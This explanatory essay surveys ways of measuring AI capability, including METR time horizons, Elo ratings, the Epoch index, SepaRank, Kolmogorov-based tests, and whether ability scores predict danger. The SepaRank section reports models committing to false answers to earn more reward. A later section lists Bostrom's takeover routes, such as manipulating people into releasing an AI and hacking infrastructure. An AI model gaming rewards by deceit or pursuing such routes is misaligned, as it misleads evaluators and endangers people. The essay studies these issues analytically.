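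Even for current AI systems, the time a task takes a human expert only loosely predicts whether the AI will succeed. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully measured difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task of that length.

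A tenfold increase in human time doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. Hours remain a ratio scale for human effort, but the additional AI ability needed for each extra hour varies.

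In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI capability has this fault. He says that without a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, nobody can tell whether a new model is a large advance or a small one. Fithian's correction makes the units more even for the systems and tasks in his data, but it can't establish their size for much longer tasks.

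### The limit near 16 hours

The first version of METR's scale ran short of hard tasks within about a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and on May 8, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

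Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a system solves three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The fitted curve also uses results from the shorter tasks, but a system that solves nearly all of those could have almost any horizon beyond their length.

The effect was visible before the notice appeared. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

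On November 20, 2026, METR released an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, AI systems designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

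Longer tasks raise the ceiling, as harder questions do on any test. But the open-ended results show that length isn't enough. A system can have a long horizon on tasks that can be checked automatically and still do poorly on work that needs judgment, so its horizon on the first kind of task, however long, doesn't measure its ability at the second.

### Whose hours?

A human-anchored scale depends on the people who supplied the anchor. Romero and colleagues describe a review by Wei and others, which found that many human baselines used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different questions, or did not report uncertainty. Romero and colleagues also mention a set of science questions on which specialists average about 70 percent and the best models score 85 to 88 percent. The models beat those specialists, but a different group of specialists might have scored higher or lower.

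METR's participants have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample exceedingly small and biased toward METR's peers, and thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The sample doesn't represent the public, but METR wants to know how long a skilled professional takes, so a random sample of adults would be worse. The small number of attempts per task is a more serious fault.

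ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14 percent. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. As with school scales, some conclusions hold even when errors make the individual numbers unreliable. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the doubling rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

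The participants also lack context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and says that its times probably overstate how long experts would need for the same tasks in their everyday jobs.

Data from inside OpenAI suggest that time horizons can differ greatly between sets of tasks. The company's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. On these tasks, the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, would be around three hours or less in October. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks.

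Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research. His evidence shows that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 12 hours of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence that the chart is wrong about METR's own tasks, because the OpenAI tasks he uses are messier and the times humans would need for them are estimates.

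Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run its models. METR itself expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, whereas units such as feet and horsepower stay the same size whatever they are used to measure.

### Tasks that nobody can finish

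For some of its tasks, METR has to estimate how long a person would take, because everyone who attempted them failed. When a few people succeed, it averages their times and leaves out the failures. Suppose ten people attempt a task and only the two most skilled finish, both in six hours. METR would rate the task at six hours, although the other eight might have needed 20 hours or might never have finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

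Such corrections assume that a person who failed would have succeeded with enough time. This is plausible for debugging a program, but harder to defend for a proof that no living mathematician can find, because more time may not help.

Timing people on tasks also becomes impractical well before the tasks become impossible. A working year is about 2,000 hours. If a system's horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach one working year in a little over two years. Timing a person on a single task of that length would take a year, during which the horizon would double three more times. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours, only about five doublings beyond one working year.

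METR can't get around this by joining shorter tasks together. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A 1,000-hour task has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. This restriction is sensible, since many people or copies of an AI system could split the separate problems between them. But it means METR can't extend its scale by adding up short lengths, as we do when we measure a bridge in feet. The difficulty of tasks doesn't add up the way their hours do, so METR has to find a real task at each new length and somebody who can say how long it takes.

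Teams could provide longer reference times, such as the two million hours that 100 people would work in ten years. But that total depends on how well the team divided the work, and much of the work in any large project splits into parts that METR would count separately. The total also does not measure how able the team's members were.

In principle, one could assign a human completion time to almost any computational task, because a patient person with pencil and paper can follow the instructions of any computer program, including an AI system. If the system takes 10^15 simple operations to solve a problem, a person doing one each second without resting would take about 32 million years. This scale has a true zero and no upper limit, and it would rank tasks far beyond human ability. But it measures how many operations the system used, which one could count without referring to a person.

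## Can AI systems be measured without a human reference?

Every scale described so far depends on people, who served as the norming sample, supplied the timings or wrote the answer key. Researchers have tried two ways of measuring AI systems without a human reference. Some rate the systems only by how they perform against one another. Others use the mathematics of computation to derive a measure of intelligence that should apply equally to a person, an animal or a program.

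### Elo ratings

The best-known relative rating is the Elo system from chess. It predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. This is the Rasch formula in different units, with an opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty, and one logit equals about 174 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, such as 20, times the difference between the actual and expected result. A player with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

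Nothing in the formula refers to people, and the ratings have no upper limit. A large lead is still hard to measure directly, because the weaker player almost never wins. The table ignores draws.

| Lead in points | Expected score | Expected losses in 100 games | Standard error of the lead after 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 35 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 | 60 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 | 175 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 550 |

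With a lead of 1,200 points, the stronger player has about a 90 percent chance of winning all 100 games, and that result would set no upper limit on the lead. Adding players of intermediate strength solves this problem. If A leads B by 400 points, B leads C by 400 and C leads D by 400, the odds in each pairing are 10 to 1, so the formula puts A's odds against D at 1,000 to 1. Playing 100 games at each step gives a standard error of about 105 points for the whole lead. Playing all 300 games between A and D would give an error of about 317 points.

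This is vertical scaling with players in place of school grades, and the intermediate players can be AI systems. It works only if the odds multiply. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Elo would give all three the same rating and wrongly predict even games between each pair.

Chess also has rules that settle who won, but the website Chatbot Arena rates language models on open-ended questions by asking people to choose the better of two answers. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human*, by arxiviq, points out that the voters' own ability limits such a system. A voter who can't follow either of two models' proofs may choose the one that is better written.

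### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI systems rarely play against each other, but many of them have taken some of the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined such results into one scale, and the research organization Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark serves as an opponent of fixed strength, much as chess puzzles can have Elo ratings. The formula is the Rasch model with a slope added:

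score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

where the score is the share of the benchmark that a model gets right. The slope is higher for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easiest and 10 percent on the middle one, so the middle one is 2.2 units harder. Model B scores 50 percent on the middle one and 10 percent on the hardest, so the hardest is another 2.2 units harder. Model C has taken only the hardest and scores 50 percent. It is therefore 4.4 units more capable than A, even though they share no benchmark.

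Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because putting the benchmarks on a common scale requires models tested on several of them. They fixed the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of 26 percent for GPT-4 and 50 percent for GPT-5.

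Epoch has since rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It has also added Bayesian modeling to show the uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about need not rise in proportion.

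Ho and colleagues used human working time to interpret gaps on their capability index. A model's score predicted the logarithm of its METR time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a horizon that doubles roughly every four months. The index can rank models without any human scores, but its units are easy to interpret only when converted into hours of human work.

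People also wrote most of the questions and the answers, so the scale cannot measure models once they reach the top of the hardest benchmark. It is uncertain well before then. Suppose the best model scores 2 percent on a new benchmark. If the slope is 1, the benchmark is 3.9 units above the model, or about seven years of progress at 0.55 units a year. If the slope is 4, it is less than one unit above, or under two years. Nobody can tell which slope is right until some model starts to do well. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

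A single number also leaves out differences between models, though the strong common factor among them makes it work as well as it does. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The problem is greater when people are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places several levels of human performance on a scale like Epoch's and calls the single axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A benchmark can't be both easy and hard on one scale, so the paper tries four.

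### How SepaRank works

If people can't write hard enough questions, AI systems might write them for each other. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this "adversarial psychometrics" in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*. Their version, SepaRank, is a game in which models take turns posing questions.

The poser writes a yes-or-no question that everybody can see and secretly commits to an answer. A panel of five other models then states the probability that the committed answer is yes. The poser earns more when the panel disagrees:

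poser's reward = 4 × variance of the stated probabilities

The factor of 4 keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This is a Brier score, on a scale where always answering 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.25, half the figure in the forecasting contest described earlier.

Suppose the committed answer is yes, and the panel's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance is 0.154, so the poser earns 0.61. The three accurate solvers each lose 0.01 and the other two each lose 0.81. The poser earns nothing from a question that all five find easy or that leaves all five equally unsure. The poser earns the most from questions that some solvers can answer and others get confidently wrong.

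These payments also discourage trick questions. In a duel between two models, one could ask "Is the number I am thinking of odd?" and win without showing any ability. In SepaRank, a solver that states a probability p for a fair coin toss has an expected penalty of

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

which is lowest at p = 0.5. A sensible panel therefore answers 0.5 throughout, the variance is zero and the poser gets nothing. The same applies to a poser that multiplies two enormous prime numbers and asks about one of them, unless some solver really can factorize the product. This defense depends on the solvers knowing when they don't know. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side 40 percent of the time while remaining confident, and its average penalty of 0.388 was worse than it would have got by always answering 0.5. A panel of such models could disagree about a coin toss.

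In each round, Han and colleagues express a model's results as poser and as solver in standard deviations from the average of all the models, then average the two. They select stronger models more often as the game goes on, so that posers can't do well just by exposing the weakest models.

### What the SepaRank tournament found

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds each. One version used questions about what a short computer program would return, and the other used ordinary questions in English. To save money, they ran every model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed.

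GPT-5.5 came first in the program version with a total of 12.9, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 9.7, and GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9. The two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.93, although the top two models were too close to separate in the English version. SepaRank's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average score on ordinary benchmarks, but with only 11 models, the 95 percent interval for that correlation is roughly 0.78 to 0.98.

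Posers could get more reward by lying about the answer. In the program version, 87 percent of the committed answers matched what the program returned, but questions with a false commitment earned 2.4 times the reward of honest ones. The solvers' penalties depended on the committed answer, even when it was wrong. One solver might work out what the program returned while another suspected a trick and gave the opposite answer, and their disagreement increased the poser's reward. In one game, a poser asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A solver that had noticed this began answering 0.5 to that poser's questions, which limited its penalty to 0.25.

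GPT-5.5 won the tournament but was also the least honest poser: 41 percent of its commitments were false, according to arxiviq. Claude Opus 4.8 was the third most accurate solver in the program version but came fifth overall because it added comments to 92 percent of its programs, and many of those comments explained what the code did. The ranking therefore mixes the ability to answer hard questions with a willingness to mislead. In the program version, the organizers could fix this by running each program and rejecting false commitments. For open-ended questions, someone would have to judge which answers were false, but SepaRank's main attraction is that it needs no judge.

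Models also copied questions that had worked. In the English version, duplicates rose from 3 percent of questions in the first five rounds to 20 percent in the last five. Some questions were about whether the solver's own pseudonym was on a list of names. The correct answer depends on the solver, so these questions can split a panel's answers without being difficult.

The correlation of 0.94 is encouraging, but it can't show that SepaRank works for models that human-written benchmarks no longer separate, because those benchmarks can confirm a ranking only where the models' scores differ. If several systems all get perfect scores, SepaRank might be ranking them by reasoning, deceit or skill at guessing what other models will say, and their benchmark scores wouldn't show which.

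SepaRank also has a ceiling. Among 11 models, none can be more than about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in any round, however far ahead it is, because its own result raises both the average and the spread. The limit for N models is √(N − 1), so adding models would raise it. IQ has a similar limit because it is also norm-referenced.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

A measure derived from mathematics would need neither a population nor a set of rivals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

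intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game or a market. Legg and Hutter scale the total reward in each environment to lie between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine must be universal, meaning it can run any program.

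Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. An agent that plays perfect chess and does nothing else would score almost zero, because the rules of chess take many bits to write down. A high score requires success in a very wide range of environments. The scale has a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward, and a maximum, because the weights can't add up to more than 1.

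Nobody can calculate this sum. Finding K means finding the shortest program that produces the environment, but some of the shorter candidates will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Any program researchers find that produces the environment sets an upper limit on K, but a shorter one may exist. For example, the first million digits of π look random, and a person who didn't recognize them might think the shortest program for them was millions of bits long, although a few lines of code can produce them all.

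The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program for one universal machine will run on another with a translator, so K changes by at most the length of the translator. This change hardly matters for an object whose shortest program is a billion bits long, but a 100-bit drop in K multiplies an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30.

Suppose somebody designs a machine on which the single digit 1 runs chess against a fixed opponent, and every other program begins with 0. The machine is still universal, but chess now has half the possible weight. The chess program that scored almost zero would then rank among the most intelligent agents in existence. The theory has no rule that excludes this machine, though most people would call it a cheat because it was built to favor one game. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, concluded in 2015 that the choice of machine makes the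 measure entirely subjective.

### Universal psychometrics

Researchers in Spain and Australia tried to turn these ideas into practical tests. They called their program universal psychometrics, which Chollet describes as extending psychometric evaluation to any intelligent system, including AI agents and animals. Chollet adds that a test for both people and machines should neither depend on knowledge that only people acquire nor give machines an unfair advantage for reacting quickly.

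In a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out an early prototype of a universal intelligence test. The test generated small artificial worlds in which the test-taker learned by trial and error which actions brought rewards. Insa Cabrera gave it to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation, to see whether a shared scale would show the expected difference in intelligence.

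People and Q-learning got similar scores on the test. Worlds chosen for their mathematical simplicity contain little that people are especially good at, such as using language or dealing with one another. Insa Cabrera suggests that later versions include social behavior and adjust complexity better. But if researchers made such changes because people scored too low, they would be giving the test a human reference, since they would be adjusting it until the ranking matched what they already believed.

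### SuperARC

Other tests use only one part of the theory, the link between understanding a pattern and describing it briefly. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000 can replace 500 numbers with "the even numbers up to 1,000", and can also predict what comes next. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in 2026, built a test on this link. They gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduced each one. Their score is

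δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real formula, ρ₂ the share for which it only listed the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share that it simply copied out. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter descriptions. GPT-4.5 listed positions for every sequence, with δ₂ at 0.419, so its score was 0.042. That was the highest of any language model. The newest ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every sequence wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting worse at basic abstraction, and that AI can make further progress only by combining language models with symbolic methods.

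These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the test doesn't directly measure the systems of late 2026. Its results for the models it covered are also hard to believe. GPT-4o mini copied all 100 sequences correctly, and GPT-5.2 can certainly copy a short string of digits. GPT-5.2's score of zero may mean that it tried to write proper formulas and made mistakes, or that the request or the processing of its answers went wrong, so the score is weak evidence of a general decline.

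The scoring has a problem too. Fewer than one binary sequence in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short descriptions. For most short sequences, copying the sequence is therefore close to the best possible answer, yet it earns at most a hundredth of a point. Only Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method got a perfect score, 1.000, and they also use that method to measure the complexity of the sequences and formulas. They say this is by design. Models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left those out of the main score because they thought the models remembered them from training.

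### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and for not checking whether a different pattern would fit equally well. His own alternative, C-test ONE, updates a test that he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It measures difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed:

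difficulty = program length in bits + log₂(running time)

Unlike K, this measure of difficulty can be calculated, because a program that runs for too long can't be the best one. Someone who tried all possible programs, shortest first, would need at most about 2^length × running time steps to find the right one, and the difficulty is the logarithm of that number. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a difficulty of about 30 bits, or a billion steps of searching.

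Hernández-Orallo uses a small language model as the reference instead of an abstract machine. A "program" is then a hint in plain English, and a hint counts as more bits when the model gives it a lower probability. If the model sees a sequence and gives the right hint a probability of one in 1,000, the hint counts as about 10 bits. If the model then needs 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) to work out the next terms, that adds about 10 more.

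To create each question, a medium-sized model first invents a rule, such as "the first letter of each chemical symbol", then uses it to generate a sequence, here H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and so on. A test-taker sees the beginning and has to supply the next five terms. The same model looks for other rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently, and the test drops the sequence if one of them is about as simple as the original. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. A small reference model must also continue the sequence correctly when given a hint. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of 151 sequences passed every check.

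The examiner can therefore be much weaker than the test-taker and still know the right answers, which is an improvement over tests whose writers must solve their own questions. The method works for problems that are easier to create than to solve, such as finding the factors of a number the examiner made by multiplying two primes. It does not work for a task such as choosing a good economic policy, because nobody starts with the answer.

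Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models. Success rates fell as the sequences got harder, with a correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and for the ten models that also had an Epoch index score, the two measures correlated at 0.76. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below a one-third success rate at 190 bits. The hardest certified sequence was at 380 bits, so the test has room for stronger systems, though Hernández-Orallo notes that it contains few questions in that range.

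He describes the result as a ratio scale, but the choice of reference model still makes a large difference. The table gives each model's approximate ability in bits, which is the midpoint between the difficulties at which it succeeds two-thirds and one-third of the time.

| | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 | 239 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 | 121 |
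| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 98 | 125 |
| Hardest certified sequence | 380 | 187 | 190 |

GPT-5.6 Sol measures 2.1 times as able as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one reference model and 1.5 times as able with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite also swap ranks when the reference model changes. The figure of 239 lies beyond the hardest sequence that Qwen3-8B could certify, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve, as do IQs above the norming sample's range.

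The bits are also easy to misread. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 73 bits, which corresponds to nearly 10^22 times as much searching when the small reference model's guesses guide the search. GPT-5.6 Sol may find the pattern in a completely different way, and nothing in the results suggests that it is 10^22 times better at anything else.

Hernández-Orallo chose language models as references partly because they contain so much human culture. "The kings and queens of England" is a short hint for a model trained on English text, but a very long program for a machine with no information about England. Using language models makes the measure meaningful to people and avoids reference machines as perverse as the one built for chess. But it also makes a sequence count as difficult when a model trained on human writing would assign its pattern a low probability.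 An AI system that used concepts people have never used might find many of the hardest sequences easy, and the number of bits would then depend more on how unfamiliar its concepts are to us than on how able it is.

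## Does a measure of ability tell us how dangerous a system is?

Even if we could accurately score any AI system's ability, however far it surpassed people's, a regulator would still have to work out what the system might do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 and thought we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions extremely well and do little else.

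We can infer something about a person from their IQ because we know how scores relate to results in life. In Bostrom's example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. Nobody has such data for IQs in the thousands. Bostrom thought Elo ratings were no better, because it matters little whether a superintelligence wins at chess. He expected similar trouble with new measures designed for machines. Scientists might find them useful, but we still couldn't tell from a superhuman score which practical goals the system could achieve.

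### What IQ predicts among people

Intelligence tests predict success at school better than success at work. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth et al., 2015) combined 240 samples, totalling more than 100,000 pupils, and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled studies that tested people and then followed them for years, and found that intelligence had a correlation of about 0.56 with education but only about 0.2 with income.

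Psychologists long estimated the correlation between cognitive ability test scores and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. Employers see only the performance of the people they hire, who usually differ less in ability than the applicants do, and this shrinks the correlation. Analysts therefore adjust it upward to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had often adjusted it too much, so psychologists had trouble extrapolating even from the people hired for a job to everyone who applied.

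A correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer but allows many exceptions. On average, people with an IQ of 130 perform 0.62 standard deviations better than people with an IQ of 100. If both IQ and performance follow bell curves, a randomly chosen worker with an IQ of 130 will outperform one with an IQ of 100 about 68 percent of the time.

Extending the same straight line to an IQ of 6,455, which is 423.7 standard deviations above the mean, gives a performance 131 standard deviations above average. But other lines fit the human data equally well. One of them is

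performance = 3 × tanh(0.31z / 3)

where z is IQ in standard deviations from the mean, and tanh is a function that is nearly straight near zero and levels off at 1. At an IQ of 130, the straight line predicts 0.62 and this curve predicts 0.61, a difference no study of employees could detect. At 6,455, the straight line predicts 131 and the curve predicts 3. A curve that steepens could fit the human data too, and would predict far more than 131. Sotala's figures on patents can't settle which is right, because they stop at the top one in 10,000 people.

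The correlations also depend on things people have besides intelligence. Able people earn more partly because universities admit them, employers hire them and the law lets them keep their wages. An AI system without a job or a bank account wouldn't benefit from a high score in the same way, while one that controlled a company's computers might benefit much more.

### Listing tasks instead

Bostrom proposed listing strategically important tasks and asking which of them a system has the skills to do. He chose six and said that a system that sufficiently excels at one has the corresponding "superpower".

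| Task | What success would allow |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning human support, or persuading people to release it |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, or taking over infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
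| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and resources |

This approach is criterion-referenced because it is based on what the system can do, but Bostrom's standard also depends on a comparison with others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI system that could hack better than any person would not qualify if the world's security engineers, working together and using their own software, could match it.

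A list of scores by domain can reveal dangers that an overall score would hide. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. Suppose a test covers 20 domains and an ordinary person scores 100 in each. A savant that scores 1,000 in hacking and in persuasion but 10 in everything else averages 109. It is probably much more dangerous than a system that scores 109 in every domain.

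*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a shorter list: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. It names specific capabilities instead of relying on the label "artificial general intelligence" because AI systems gain different abilities at different times. In 2024, for example, AI models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The list leaves out strategy and persuasion, which are harder to test than hacking but may matter as much to a system trying to gain power.

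*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom's argument relies on three different meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most cognitive tasks that people can do, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Only the first meaning makes it likely that a superintelligent system would have all six superpowers, since a brilliant planner might be poor at language or laboratory science. But his argument that intelligence could grow explosively seems to need a single quantity that keeps increasing. A commenter replied that a system could improve several abilities at once.

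The objection is a good reason not to infer the six superpowers from a general score. It weakens the case for the list itself much less, because an evaluator can test hacking or persuasion directly without defining intelligence.

Another objection is that greater intelligence may not bring much more power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, noted that brains grew enormously before humans evolved, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

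People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but far less power, which offers some support for Davis. This is less reassuring about AI systems, because they learn during training from much of the knowledge that people have accumulated since then.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is a simple way to test how far resources can make up for a lack of skill. When players are of unequal strength, the stronger one sometimes starts with a piece missing, which is called playing at "odds".

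In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549, with some of its pieces removed. He put his own rating at about 1100, which would give him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, he won two of the first four games. When it played without one rook, he took about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win.

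He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, he began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that any strong player would beat AlphaZero, a chess program rated around 3500, if AlphaZero played without its queen. Using the rule of thumb that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, the paper estimates that AlphaZero would then play at about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

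Games against another program suggest that this estimate was much too low, at least for fast chess. Volunteers have built versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero for playing at odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needs to be close to the level of an international master, roughly 2400, just to break even in fast games against the version that starts without its queen. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, has also played Leela at odds. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, reports that Nakamura drew a very fast match in which Leela had no queen, lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without one rook, and lost 14 to 2 when it played without one knight.

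In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, in which each player had three minutes plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one player, Jeffery Xiong, won more games than he lost. His score was 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day.

More thinking time helps the human a great deal. In Jerusalem, the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at fast-game speed with a rook missing. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela's performance rating was about 2321. In fast games against top grandmasters with the same handicap, it was about 2909.

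If Leela plays at about 3500 with all its pieces, an extra rook made up for nearly 1,200 rating points of skill in the slow games and about 600 in the fast ones. These figures are rough because fast and slow games have separate ratings. But they show that the same advantage in resources is worth less at a faster pace, so a faster pace favors the machine.

The value of an extra piece also depends on who has it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master and 600 to a player rated 1800. It may be worth only 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children that age keep losing pieces by mistake. Even the strong players in Jerusalem who had an extra rook won only with at least 97 percent accuracy, by the playing website's measure, and some lost with more than 90 percent.

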